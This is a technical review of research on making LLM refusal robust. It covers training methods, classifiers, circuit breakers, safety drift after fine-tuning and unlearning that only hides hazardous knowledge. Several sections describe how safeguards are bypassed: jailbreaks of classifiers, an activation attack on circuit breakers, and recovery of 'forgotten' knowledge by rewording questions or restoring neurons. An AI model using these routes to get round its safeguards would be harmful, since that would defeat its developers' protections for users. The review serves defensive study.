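General knowledge scores changed by less than a point in every model, though none of the benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests. The gains are large but uneven, and the Qwen-2.5 model still failed almost half the time. On Llama-2, the recovery training of Qi and colleagues did about as well, with a rate of 0.8%. That training added the missing examples without correcting for fading signals, so the results don't show that the newer explanation is correct.

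### Three training methods compared

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether a better training method could make refusal both robust and easy to adjust. They trained three pretrained models to refuse in three ways, then examined the result inside each model.

The first method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, adds a written argument about whether the request is safe before each answer. The third was odds ratio preference optimization, or ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with a comparison of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

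loss = fine-tuning loss on y⁺ − β × log σ( log( odds(y⁺) ÷ odds(y⁻) ) ),

where the odds of an answer are p ÷ (1 − p) and σ is the same function as in DPO. Unlike DPO, it needs no frozen copy of the model.

The two fine-tuning methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may come partly from the data, although the paper presents this as a comparison of training objectives alone.

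The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer on two jailbreak tests, and how often it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
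| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the strongest protection overall, but its models refused about a third of the harmless requests. Supervised fine-tuning gave weaker protection and refused more harmless requests in nearly every comparison. Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost no harmless requests but gave harmful answers to 39% of the WildJailbreak prompts. The methods were also vulnerable to different kinds of jailbreak, so testing with only one kind could rank them wrongly.

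### How training changes where refusal happens

To locate refusal, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They computed a refusal direction at each layer by the difference of means, then patched activations from the harmless prompt into the harmful one. They measured

effect = (score after patch − harmful score) ÷ (harmless score − harmful score),

where each score is the gap between the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token. An effect of 1 means the patch makes the model treat the harmful prompt like the harmless one, so the patched component was promoting refusal. A negative effect means the component was holding refusal back.

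In Llama, the components that most affected refusal depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, an attention head that suppressed refusal had the largest effect (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it was a feed-forward layer that promoted refusal (+0.90). With ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward layers. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal almost evenly across the components tested, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few feed-forward layers with opposing effects. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effects under every method.

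In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. The ranking of individual components is less certain. Across resampled sets of prompts, Gemma's rankings had correlations of only 0.45 under supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 under ORPO, as one would expect if the components matter about equally. In two runs of the same ORPO model, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts also switched from refusal to compliance.

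The researchers then tested whether these findings could guide a correction. Steering the full activations toward refusal worked in Gemma without lowering its score on a 200-question version of MMLU. In Llama, strong steering cut that score from 28–36% to 0–4%. Qwen kept its score with steering at some layers but not at others.

The layers with the largest patching effects were not the best ones to steer. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering those layers cut jailbreak success by 5.8 percentage points, while steering the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut it by 18.8. Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch when editing facts.

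Steering single attention heads failed each time. Llama's output became repetitive. The version of Gemma trained with supervised fine-tuning barely changed, probably because other components compensated. The ORPO version refused more harmless requests than it did under full-activation steering.

### Robust refusal and easy correction

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem conclude that safe refusal should meet three conditions, and that no method met them all:

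- Refusal does not rest on a few fragile components.
- Pushing the model toward safety does not cost it capability.
- A developer can correct refusal with small, local edits.

Supervised fine-tuning left Llama dependent on a few heads and made all three models refuse many harmless requests. Training Gemma with reasoning produced the most correctable model, but it concentrated refusal in a few layers and made every answer longer and more expensive. ORPO spread refusal out in Gemma, but the model then refused too much and was hard to correct through a single head.

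The first and third conditions are in tension because spreading refusal across many components makes it both harder to break and harder to edit. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 1. In one model, a single component contributes a score of 2, and in another, ten components contribute 0.2 each. If one component fails, the first model stops refusing, while the second still scores 1.8 and refuses. But if both models wrongly refuse a harmless chemistry question, a developer can correct the first by adjusting one component and must adjust five to correct the second.

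The conflict isn't absolute, because one direction can influence many components at once. When the researchers steered the whole activation of Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal, it refused 20.4% of harmless requests instead of 31.2%, with only a slight rise in jailbreak success. They tried local edits only on attention heads, even where feed-forward layers had the largest effects. These methods fell short on nine models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, but the results don't rule out a method that would succeed.

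*NeuroBreak* (2025) describes a tool that finds neurons involved in safety and fine-tunes only those neurons, using jailbreaks that succeeded. This takes less than a minute for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the tool trains on templated refusals, which, as noted earlier, later training can easily overwrite.

### Classifiers around the model

A company that runs its own model can add a second barrier without changing how the model itself refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model generates examples of both kinds, which other programs translate, rephrase and disguise. The developers then train two classifiers on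 these examples. One checks the input, and the other reads the answer token by token and can stop it partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that used classifiers to block jailbreaks. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without classifiers. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty program eventually found one universal jailbreak.

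The first system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they had a smaller classifier check every exchange first and pass only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

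In the final system, the first stage is a probe on the activations of the model it protects. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no cost. It reads every layer and averages its scores over neighboring tokens, which prevents one odd word from triggering it. During training, the loss gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe isn't penalized for treating the innocent beginning of a harmful exchange as innocent. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where

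final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination beats either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
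| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% as much computing as the model itself.

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the first system's rate. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the published figure for the old system. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

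Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, although experts outside the bounty program had found some for the two-stage version. Anthropic argues that attackers will find internal activations harder to manipulate than outputs. However, the successful jailbreaks studied by Jain and colleagues had activations like those of safe requests, which is a reason for caution. A probe that checks activations throughout the answer has more chances to detect a jailbreak, as *Any-Depth Alignment* would predict.

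The approach has spread to openly released tools. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a request classifier with a constitution that describes legitimate uses, such as journalism and victim support, alongside each forbidden one. Even the systems that read activations are filters, so they cannot protect a model that people download and run themselves.

### Training on internal representations

Protection for an open model has to be in its weights. Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), aim at the internal states that produce harmful text instead of at the requests that lead to it. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself and minimizes

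loss = *a* × max(0, similarity to the copy on harmful text) + *b* × distance from the copy on ordinary text.

The similarity is a cosine, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction until they are perpendicular to it. The second term keeps other activations as they were. Training starts with all the weight on *a* and ends with *a* and *b* equal. The harmful examples often contain the answer without the request, so the model learns to respond to what it is writing, regardless of what led to it.

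| Model and training | Average harmful compliance, ten test conditions | Optimized-prompt attack (GCG) | Conversation score (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 76.7% | 88.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training on text | 31.7% | 7.8% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 38.1% | 44.5% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 2.5% | 8.00 |

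Adversarial training on text teaches a model to refuse particular attacks. The version in the table was trained against GCG and slightly outperformed circuit breakers on that attack, but it did much worse on average and lost conversational quality. Circuit breakers generalized better, which fits the idea that different attacks must all pass through similar internal states. The circuit breaker training data included XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so XSTest could not serve as a held-out test for excessive refusal.

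*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon weakened the strongest claims for circuit breakers. It modified an attack that works on a model's internal numbers, and the attack succeeded every time. Such attacks require access to the weights and may not carry over to ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show how well circuit breakers protect a model offered only as a service. For an open model, it means the harmful states were still there, though harder to reach.

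*DeepRefusal*, a method from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction has been removed. During training, the direction is removed at random, using the same ablation as in steering. This is also adversarial training, but it prepares the model for a failure of its own refusal mechanism instead of for a list of prompts. If it succeeds, refusal no longer depends on one direction, which addresses the fragility that Nguyen, Dras and Naseem describe. However, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also cite work that found several independent directions behind refusal, so a model that still refuses without one direction may depend on others that its training never removed.

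## Testing whether a fix survives new inputs and further training

A test can show that a fix depends on something only if the test changes that thing. Developers who test a fix only on the kinds of input used to make it therefore won't find out what it depends on. It makes sense to test in stages, each changing something the earlier stages kept the same.

### Six tests in order

| Test | What changes | What a failure suggests |
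|---|---|---|
| New wording | The sentences, but not their meaning | The fix depends on particular phrases |
| New format | The form of the question or answer | The fix acts on only one route to the answer |
| New domain | The subject | The fix covers only subjects like those in its data |
| Long conversations | The number of turns and the amount of text | The fix fades, or rare failures add up |
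| Harmless further fine-tuning | The weights | The old process remained and can become active again |
| Inspection of internals | What the developer can see | The old process is present but inactive |

The tests near the top need only new prompts. Fine-tuning requires computing power and the ability to train the model, and inspection requires access to the model's weights and some idea of which process caused the behavior.

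To test whether a fix survives new wording, a developer can ask people who have not seen the fix to rewrite each prompt without changing its meaning. If the fix fails on none of *n* independent prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so 100 prompts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 3%. The choice of prompts also matters, because the same model can look safe on one collection of harmful requests and unsafe on another. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless medical text. The resulting model refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

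A fix that works for any wording of a question may still fail when the format changes. For example, a fix aimed at the attention heads that Gupta and colleagues linked to caving could work for every rewording of a multiple-choice question but fail once the developer removed the answer options.

The subject of the test prompts can matter as much as their format. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. In tests about fair lending, however, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, a problem the general test alone would have largely missed. The paper also describes a collapse in fair-lending refusals to zero, but they started at only 8.3%. The fair-lending percentages are all consistent with a set of 24 prompts.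 If that was the size, refusals fell from two to none while biased answers rose from 16 to 23, which makes the increase in biased answers the better evidence.

Long conversations can defeat a fix that works in single exchanges, and for two different reasons. If a model fails in 1% of turns and the failures are independent,

chance of at least one failure in *n* turns = 1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 18% for a conversation of 20 turns. Or the failure rate may rise as the conversation goes on, because the model follows its own recent text more than an earlier instruction. Claude Mythos 5 behaved this way when a reminder of its limits lost much of its effect after three of the model's own turns. A developer can separate the two cases by recording the failure rate at each turn. A flat rate means that the fix has a small constant weakness, and a rising one means that its influence is fading.

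The tests so far don't change the model's weights. In the next test, the developer trains the fixed model on harmless data with no examples of the unwanted behavior, then repeats the earlier tests. If the behavior returns, the new data cannot have taught it directly, so the process behind it probably remained after the fix. He, Jiang and colleagues saw this when training on unrelated reasoning problems nearly doubled a model's use of wrong hints. The developer should also give the unfixed model the same training, in case the new data encourages the behavior for some other reason.

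The choice of harmless data affects how hard this test is. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards weaken more when the new data resembles the data that originally taught the model to be safe. Less similar data reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. The test should therefore include one training set that resembles the examples used to make the fix and another that resembles the data customers are likely to use.

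A fix can pass even this test because the extra training happened not to affect the old process, so the developer also examines the fixed model's internals by repeating the original diagnosis with the same probes and patches. If restoring a few components to their old values brings the behavior back, the fix was suppression. Probe results are less conclusive. A probe may find nothing because the model holds the information in a form the probe cannot read, or it may detect information that the model no longer uses.

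### Where the wrapper idea came from

The reason to expect old behavior to survive a fix comes largely from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023). In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they asked whether fine-tuning removes an ability learned in pretraining or merely adds something on top. Nobody knows exactly which abilities a large language model has, so they built small models whose abilities they knew.

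In their main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. Pretraining included a great deal of practice at counting *a* and, in one version, almost none at counting *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could get every training example right by counting the *a*'s and adding one:

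output = g(f(string)), where f counts the *a*'s and g adds 1.

A wrapper, g, is a small change that transforms the result of an old ability without altering the ability itself. Suppose a model that can count *a*'s is trained to count *b*'s, and the wrapper it learns just adds 1 to its count of *a*'s. For a string with three *a*'s and four *b*'s, the model gives the right answer, 4. For a string with three *a*'s and seven *b*'s, it still gives 4, although the right answer is 7.

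The model's behavior matched this account. When it had little training on *b*, it counted *b*'s well only in strings that preserved the relationship with *a*. To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved counting of *a*. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the model worse at the task it had learned in fine-tuning. A simple probe could also read the number of *a*'s from the model's activations, so the model was still computing a count that it no longer output.

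The researchers then fine-tuned the model again to count *a*. When pretraining had included plenty of practice with both letters, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps, even though the previous fine-tuning had lasted 10,000. When pretraining had included little practice with *b*, it took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500 steps, and learned only with larger steps. The old ability therefore made relearning much faster in the first case and moderately faster in the second.

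Throughout the experiments, the old computation nearly always survived when the training steps were a hundredth as large as in pretraining, but fine-tuning sometimes altered it when they were a tenth as large. So fine-tuning often leaves only a wrapper around the old computation, but not always. Two of the researchers, Jain and Lubana, later found similarly small weight changes behind refusal.

The researchers ran a more realistic test on models that write simple English stories. They pretrained models to include a given feature, such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to leave it out, and then trained them to include it again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model, for two models that had largely stopped writing twists and a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

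| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop, larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to stop, smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models looked the same at the start, and only retraining revealed the difference. But nearly every percentage the paper reports for these stories is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. The gap between the first model and the control at 30 steps would then be nine stories to five. The training loss is firmer evidence, because for the models that could once write twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

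### Safety drift after harmless training

Fine-tuning can mask a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Customers often fine-tune models that already have this tendency, and the models may then refuse fewer harmful requests even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Researchers call this safety drift.

Seth and colleagues measured it with SafeTune, a software library they released in September 2026. They fine-tuned four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless material, which gave 16 new versions, or checkpoints. Their score is the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests, and

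drift = score after fine-tuning − score before.

The table gives the drift in percentage points after one pass through the data.

| Model | Score before | Math | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
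| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 checkpoints refused harmful requests less often than the models they came from. Training on general instructions lowered refusal rates a lot in every model, while training on math lowered them little or not at all. Code had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, but it left the smaller Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. A developer therefore cannot predict drift from the subject of the data alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain drops of 20 points or more in so many models.

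One interpretation is that refusal survives in the drifted model but has lost its influence. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* examines how changing a model's weights affects its loss on harmful content. Fine-tuning preserved the overall shape of this relationship, and the paper suggests that safety behavior has moved to less influential parts of the weights instead of disappearing. If so, fine-tuning would suppress good behavior the same way it suppresses bad behavior.

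### Why SafeTune's repairs have no ranking

SafeTune also includes dozens of methods for restoring refusal. Task arithmetic, the quickest of those compared, takes a few seconds and involves no training:

new weights = drifted weights + α × (aligned model's weights − base model's weights).

The difference in parentheses should represent what safety training added, and α sets how much of it to put back. The missing behavior comes from another model, so success does not show that the drifted model had kept its old refusal behavior.

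Another method repeats the fine-tuning from the start, with a safeguard that limits how much the training weakens refusal. An unlearning method trains the drifted model against harmful answers. The table shows refusal scores for four of the checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Before fine-tuning | Drifted | Task arithmetic | Retraining with a safeguard | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
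| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The scores in each row are not a fair ranking of the methods, which start from different models and need different materials. Safeguarded retraining begins with the original model, which still refuses. The other two begin with the drifted model, which scores 64.5 points lower on the bottom row. Retraining requires the customer's data, which only the customer may have, while task arithmetic requires an aligned reference model and unlearning requires examples of what to forget. Seth and colleagues decline to rank the methods for these reasons, and because every result comes from one run.

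The score is also hard to interpret, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. In nine of the 12 repairs in the table, the model ended up refusing more than it did before any drift. These models may have become better at recognizing harm, or they may refuse more of everything. Seth and colleagues measure refusals of harmless requests separately for this reason. A repair that only restored the original process should bring the score back to about 80%, so 99.1% suggests that unlearning added something new.

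Some of these methods also rely on the assumption that safety occupies its own part of the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tested this assumption in five open models. The main directions of weight change between a base model and its aligned version were powerful for learning in general. Training restricted to these directions made a model more useful or more harmful, depending on the data. A method that protects or restores them may therefore affect much more than refusal, and their existence does not prove that a developer has found the cause of safe behavior.

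### A direction that leads back

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that models drift because the long early phases of training set their dominant behavior, and alignment changes it only slightly. On this account, later fine-tuning tends to return a model to that earlier behavior, whatever the new data is about. The same tendency could explain why knowledge that a developer tried to remove can return.

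To test this, the researchers used the model's training history to define a direction pointing back toward its earlier behavior. They measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the direction in which fine-tuning was changing the model's activations. The similarity was 0.43 after a single training step and 0.65 by step 20. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions.

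That comparison is easier to pass than it looks because it is based on the assumption that activations vary equally in every direction. In real models, a few directions usually account for much of the variation, so two unrelated changes can line up fairly well by chance. An intervention provided stronger evidence: when the researchers prevented fine-tuning from moving the model along the direction, the rate of harmful answers fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the task. The reported uncertainties are 4.0 and 1.5 points, so the two ranges don't overlap.

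Blocking the movement also changed the final similarity from 0.65 to −0.21, so the model moved somewhat away from its earlier behavior rather than staying still, which may explain some of the benefit. Other changes must also contribute to the harmful behavior, because 8.5% of answers remained harmful. The paper does not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety, so its result is compatible with the finding that safety has no separate region in the weights.

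Developers could use the direction as an early warning as well as a possible safeguard. It was already visible after one step, long before a customer would finish fine-tuning and test the result. But measuring it requires a record of how the model behaved earlier in training, which many people who fine-tune an open model do not have.

### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

Facts provide the clearest test of whether a fix has removed something from a model or only hidden it. A model might start refusing again for many reasons, but it is unlikely to produce an obscure fact that nobody has told it since the fix unless the fact was still there. Unlearning here means further training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks.

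Changing the question is often enough to reveal information that a fix was meant to remove. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which models appeared on standard tests to have forgotten information, but revealed it when researchers reworded the questions and used prompts designed to draw it out. *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. This is the highest result, not an average, but it shows that a fix can fail badly on even the easiest tests to run in the plan.

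In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. After unlearning, some of the models scored close to 25% when choosing among A, B, C and D, about the same as guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model can lose the ability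 to pick the right letter but still favor the right text, so a developer who checked only the letters would have called the removal a success.

The other nine models have not necessarily lost the knowledge. It may remain in a form that this test does not reveal, or the training may have damaged the models so badly that their rankings mean little.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways that models hide an answer. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the computation from then on. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, the right answer forms in the middle layers, and the model suppresses it just before the output. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with one method.

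Interventions support this account. In several cases, returning only a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made the model rank some of the suppressed answers first again. For two of the methods, unlearning had shifted the model's activations in one consistent direction whenever it read about cybersecurity. Removing that shift raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

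The restored neurons probably did not bring the knowledge back with them. In a companion study from the same program, researchers tried to delete 18 individual facts from a model, and 15 of them each required removing 44 to 273 neurons. If one fact involves that many neurons, the few dozen restored neurons can hardly contain the answers to a whole set of questions and are more likely to be the wrapper.

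The companion study also shows that deleting a fact can lead a model to give a false answer in its place. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of saying that it was unsure. The knowledge was no longer available, but the repair was incomplete. Shared components make precise deletion even harder. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the word "John" both to questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth gospel.

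### Telling recovery from relearning

Further training can reveal hidden knowledge, but it can also teach the knowledge again, so a test needs to distinguish the two. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this by splitting the facts that unlearning was meant to remove into two groups. They trained the model on the first group and tested it on the second, which nobody could work out from the first. 凤凰网 reports that accuracy on the second group rose to 88% of its level before unlearning. The model could not have learned those answers from the training, so it must have kept most of them.

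The same design works for other behaviors. A developer who has trained a model not to cave under pressure can briefly retrain it to cave in one subject, then test it in other subjects and compare it with a model that never caved and was given the same retraining. The story-writing experiment needed such a control because models with no earlier training on twists also learned to write them eventually.

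It is still unclear why unlearning so often fails this way. In *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest that part of the reason is the table of numbers that the model looks up for each token before its layers run. Most methods change only the layers, so the table can keep traces of the knowledge. They propose making precise edits to the table as well. Another possible reason, suggested by the trigger-like and output-blocking mechanisms, is that unlearning usually rewards a model for not producing an answer, and blocking the answer is the smallest change that earns the reward.

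How much hidden knowledge matters depends on who has access to the weights. If a company keeps them private, blocking an answer may be enough, provided the block holds under new wording and in long conversations. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, and a method that only hides knowledge offers much less protection.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The alternative is to filter the material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. A developer runs a classifier over the documents and discards those on the unwanted subject, or removes only the relevant passages. The model then has no old ability for a wrapper to cover or for harmless fine-tuning to bring back.

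The story-writing control is a small-scale version of this approach. The model that had never seen twists was well behind the others after 300 steps of retraining but had caught up after 3,000. In that experiment, filtering delayed the ability but could not stop someone with enough suitable data from teaching it to the model. Stories are a weak stand-in for hazardous science, which takes far more data to learn, so filtering might delay that knowledge for much longer.

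Filtering has limits even if the resulting model passes every robustness test. It can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. The classifier will miss some harmful documents and discard some harmless ones. A model that lacks a fact can still use it if a user or a search tool supplies it in the prompt. Filtering also removes the knowledge for all users, including people who defend computer systems or develop vaccines.

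Some newer methods try to keep the knowledge separate instead. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, researchers in a program run by Anthropic confine dangerous knowledge to a subset of the model's parameters during training, so that a developer can easily remove it afterwards. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work by the research company AE Studio that also aims to let trusted users keep access to knowledge others cannot reach. Both depend on how cleanly the knowledge separates, and neurons like the one for "John" are a reason to doubt that the separation will be perfect. To test it, developers should remove those parameters and compare the model with one whose pretraining data never contained the material. If the first model relearns the subject faster than the second learns it, the remaining parameters must have stored some of the knowledge.

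## Measuring what a fix breaks

A fix that survives new wording and further training can still cause errors on questions the model used to answer correctly. Developers often check for this by comparing average scores before and after the fix, but damage doesn't show up in the average if improvements elsewhere cancel it out.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) shows that many of a model's answers can change while its score stays almost the same. The researchers gave models 1,700 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with the options in reverse order. On the second run, one model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 62 errors but got 56 questions wrong that it had previously got right, for a net gain of six correct answers, or 0.4 percentage points. It also switched from one wrong answer to another on 52 questions. Gains and losses can cancel in the same way when a developer tries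 to fix a problem by changing a model or its prompt. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip, and measures how often it happens when a new model replaces an old one.

To show what a fix did, a developer needs to report five counts.

| Before the fix | After the fix | Count to report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Errors corrected |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Errors turned into other errors |
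| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Errors left unchanged |
| Right | Right | Right answers kept |
| Right | Wrong | Right answers broken |

The change in accuracy depends only on the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers broken. A fix that corrects 60 errors and breaks 50 right answers changes accuracy by the same amount as one that corrects 10 errors and breaks none.

### Where a corrected decision ends up

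Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, counted these outcomes for models that use software tools. Such a model has to choose whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Their procedure, SAKIKO, groups errors by the right action and the action the model chose instead, such as calling a tool when it should have declined. For each group, they train a probe to recognize the error and compute a steering direction to correct it. When a probe detects a likely error, the system runs the input again with the direction added.

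Suppose steering makes a model ask for more information instead of searching for flights. If the user left out the departure city, this corrects an error. If the user wanted a flight's status, which the available tools cannot check, the model should have declined, so steering replaces one error with another. If the user gave all the necessary details, the model should have searched, so steering introduces an error. The change in behavior is the same in each case, but the number of correct decisions changes by +1, 0 or −1, respectively.

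Li and Li therefore measure how often errors end up at the right action:

target-hit rate = errors that moved to the right action ÷ errors that left the original wrong action.

They also measure damage in two ways:

overall damage rate = right decisions broken ÷ all decisions that were right before the fix,

touched damage rate = right decisions broken ÷ right decisions that the fix touched.

A fix touches a decision when the probe triggers steering, whether or not the decision then changes.

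In one run with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the system steered 293 decisions, of which 200 had been wrong and 93 right. Steering corrected 107 of the errors, changed 46 to a different wrong action and left 47 unchanged. The target-hit rate was 107 of the 153 errors that changed, or 69.9%. Steering also made 52 of the 93 right decisions wrong, so the net gain was 107 − 52 = 55 right decisions.

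The fix touched 93 of the 264 decisions that were right beforehand and broke 52 of them, which is 55.9% of those it touched and 19.7% of the total. The 19.7% rate measures the overall loss on this test, while the 55.9% rate measures the risk to a right decision when the probe mistakenly flags it. The second rate is more useful if the model will meet many inputs that set off the probe. Even with a stricter confidence threshold of 0.9 for the probe, the fix still broke more than half of the right decisions it touched.

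This was the most damaging of five runs, some of which used different settings. Across the five, the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52, while the net gain stayed between 53 and 67. A developer looking only at the net gain would have seen little difference between the runs. Even the least damaging run broke 6% of all right decisions, above the 5% limit that Li and Li adopted for later experiments.

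### Similar gains, different errors

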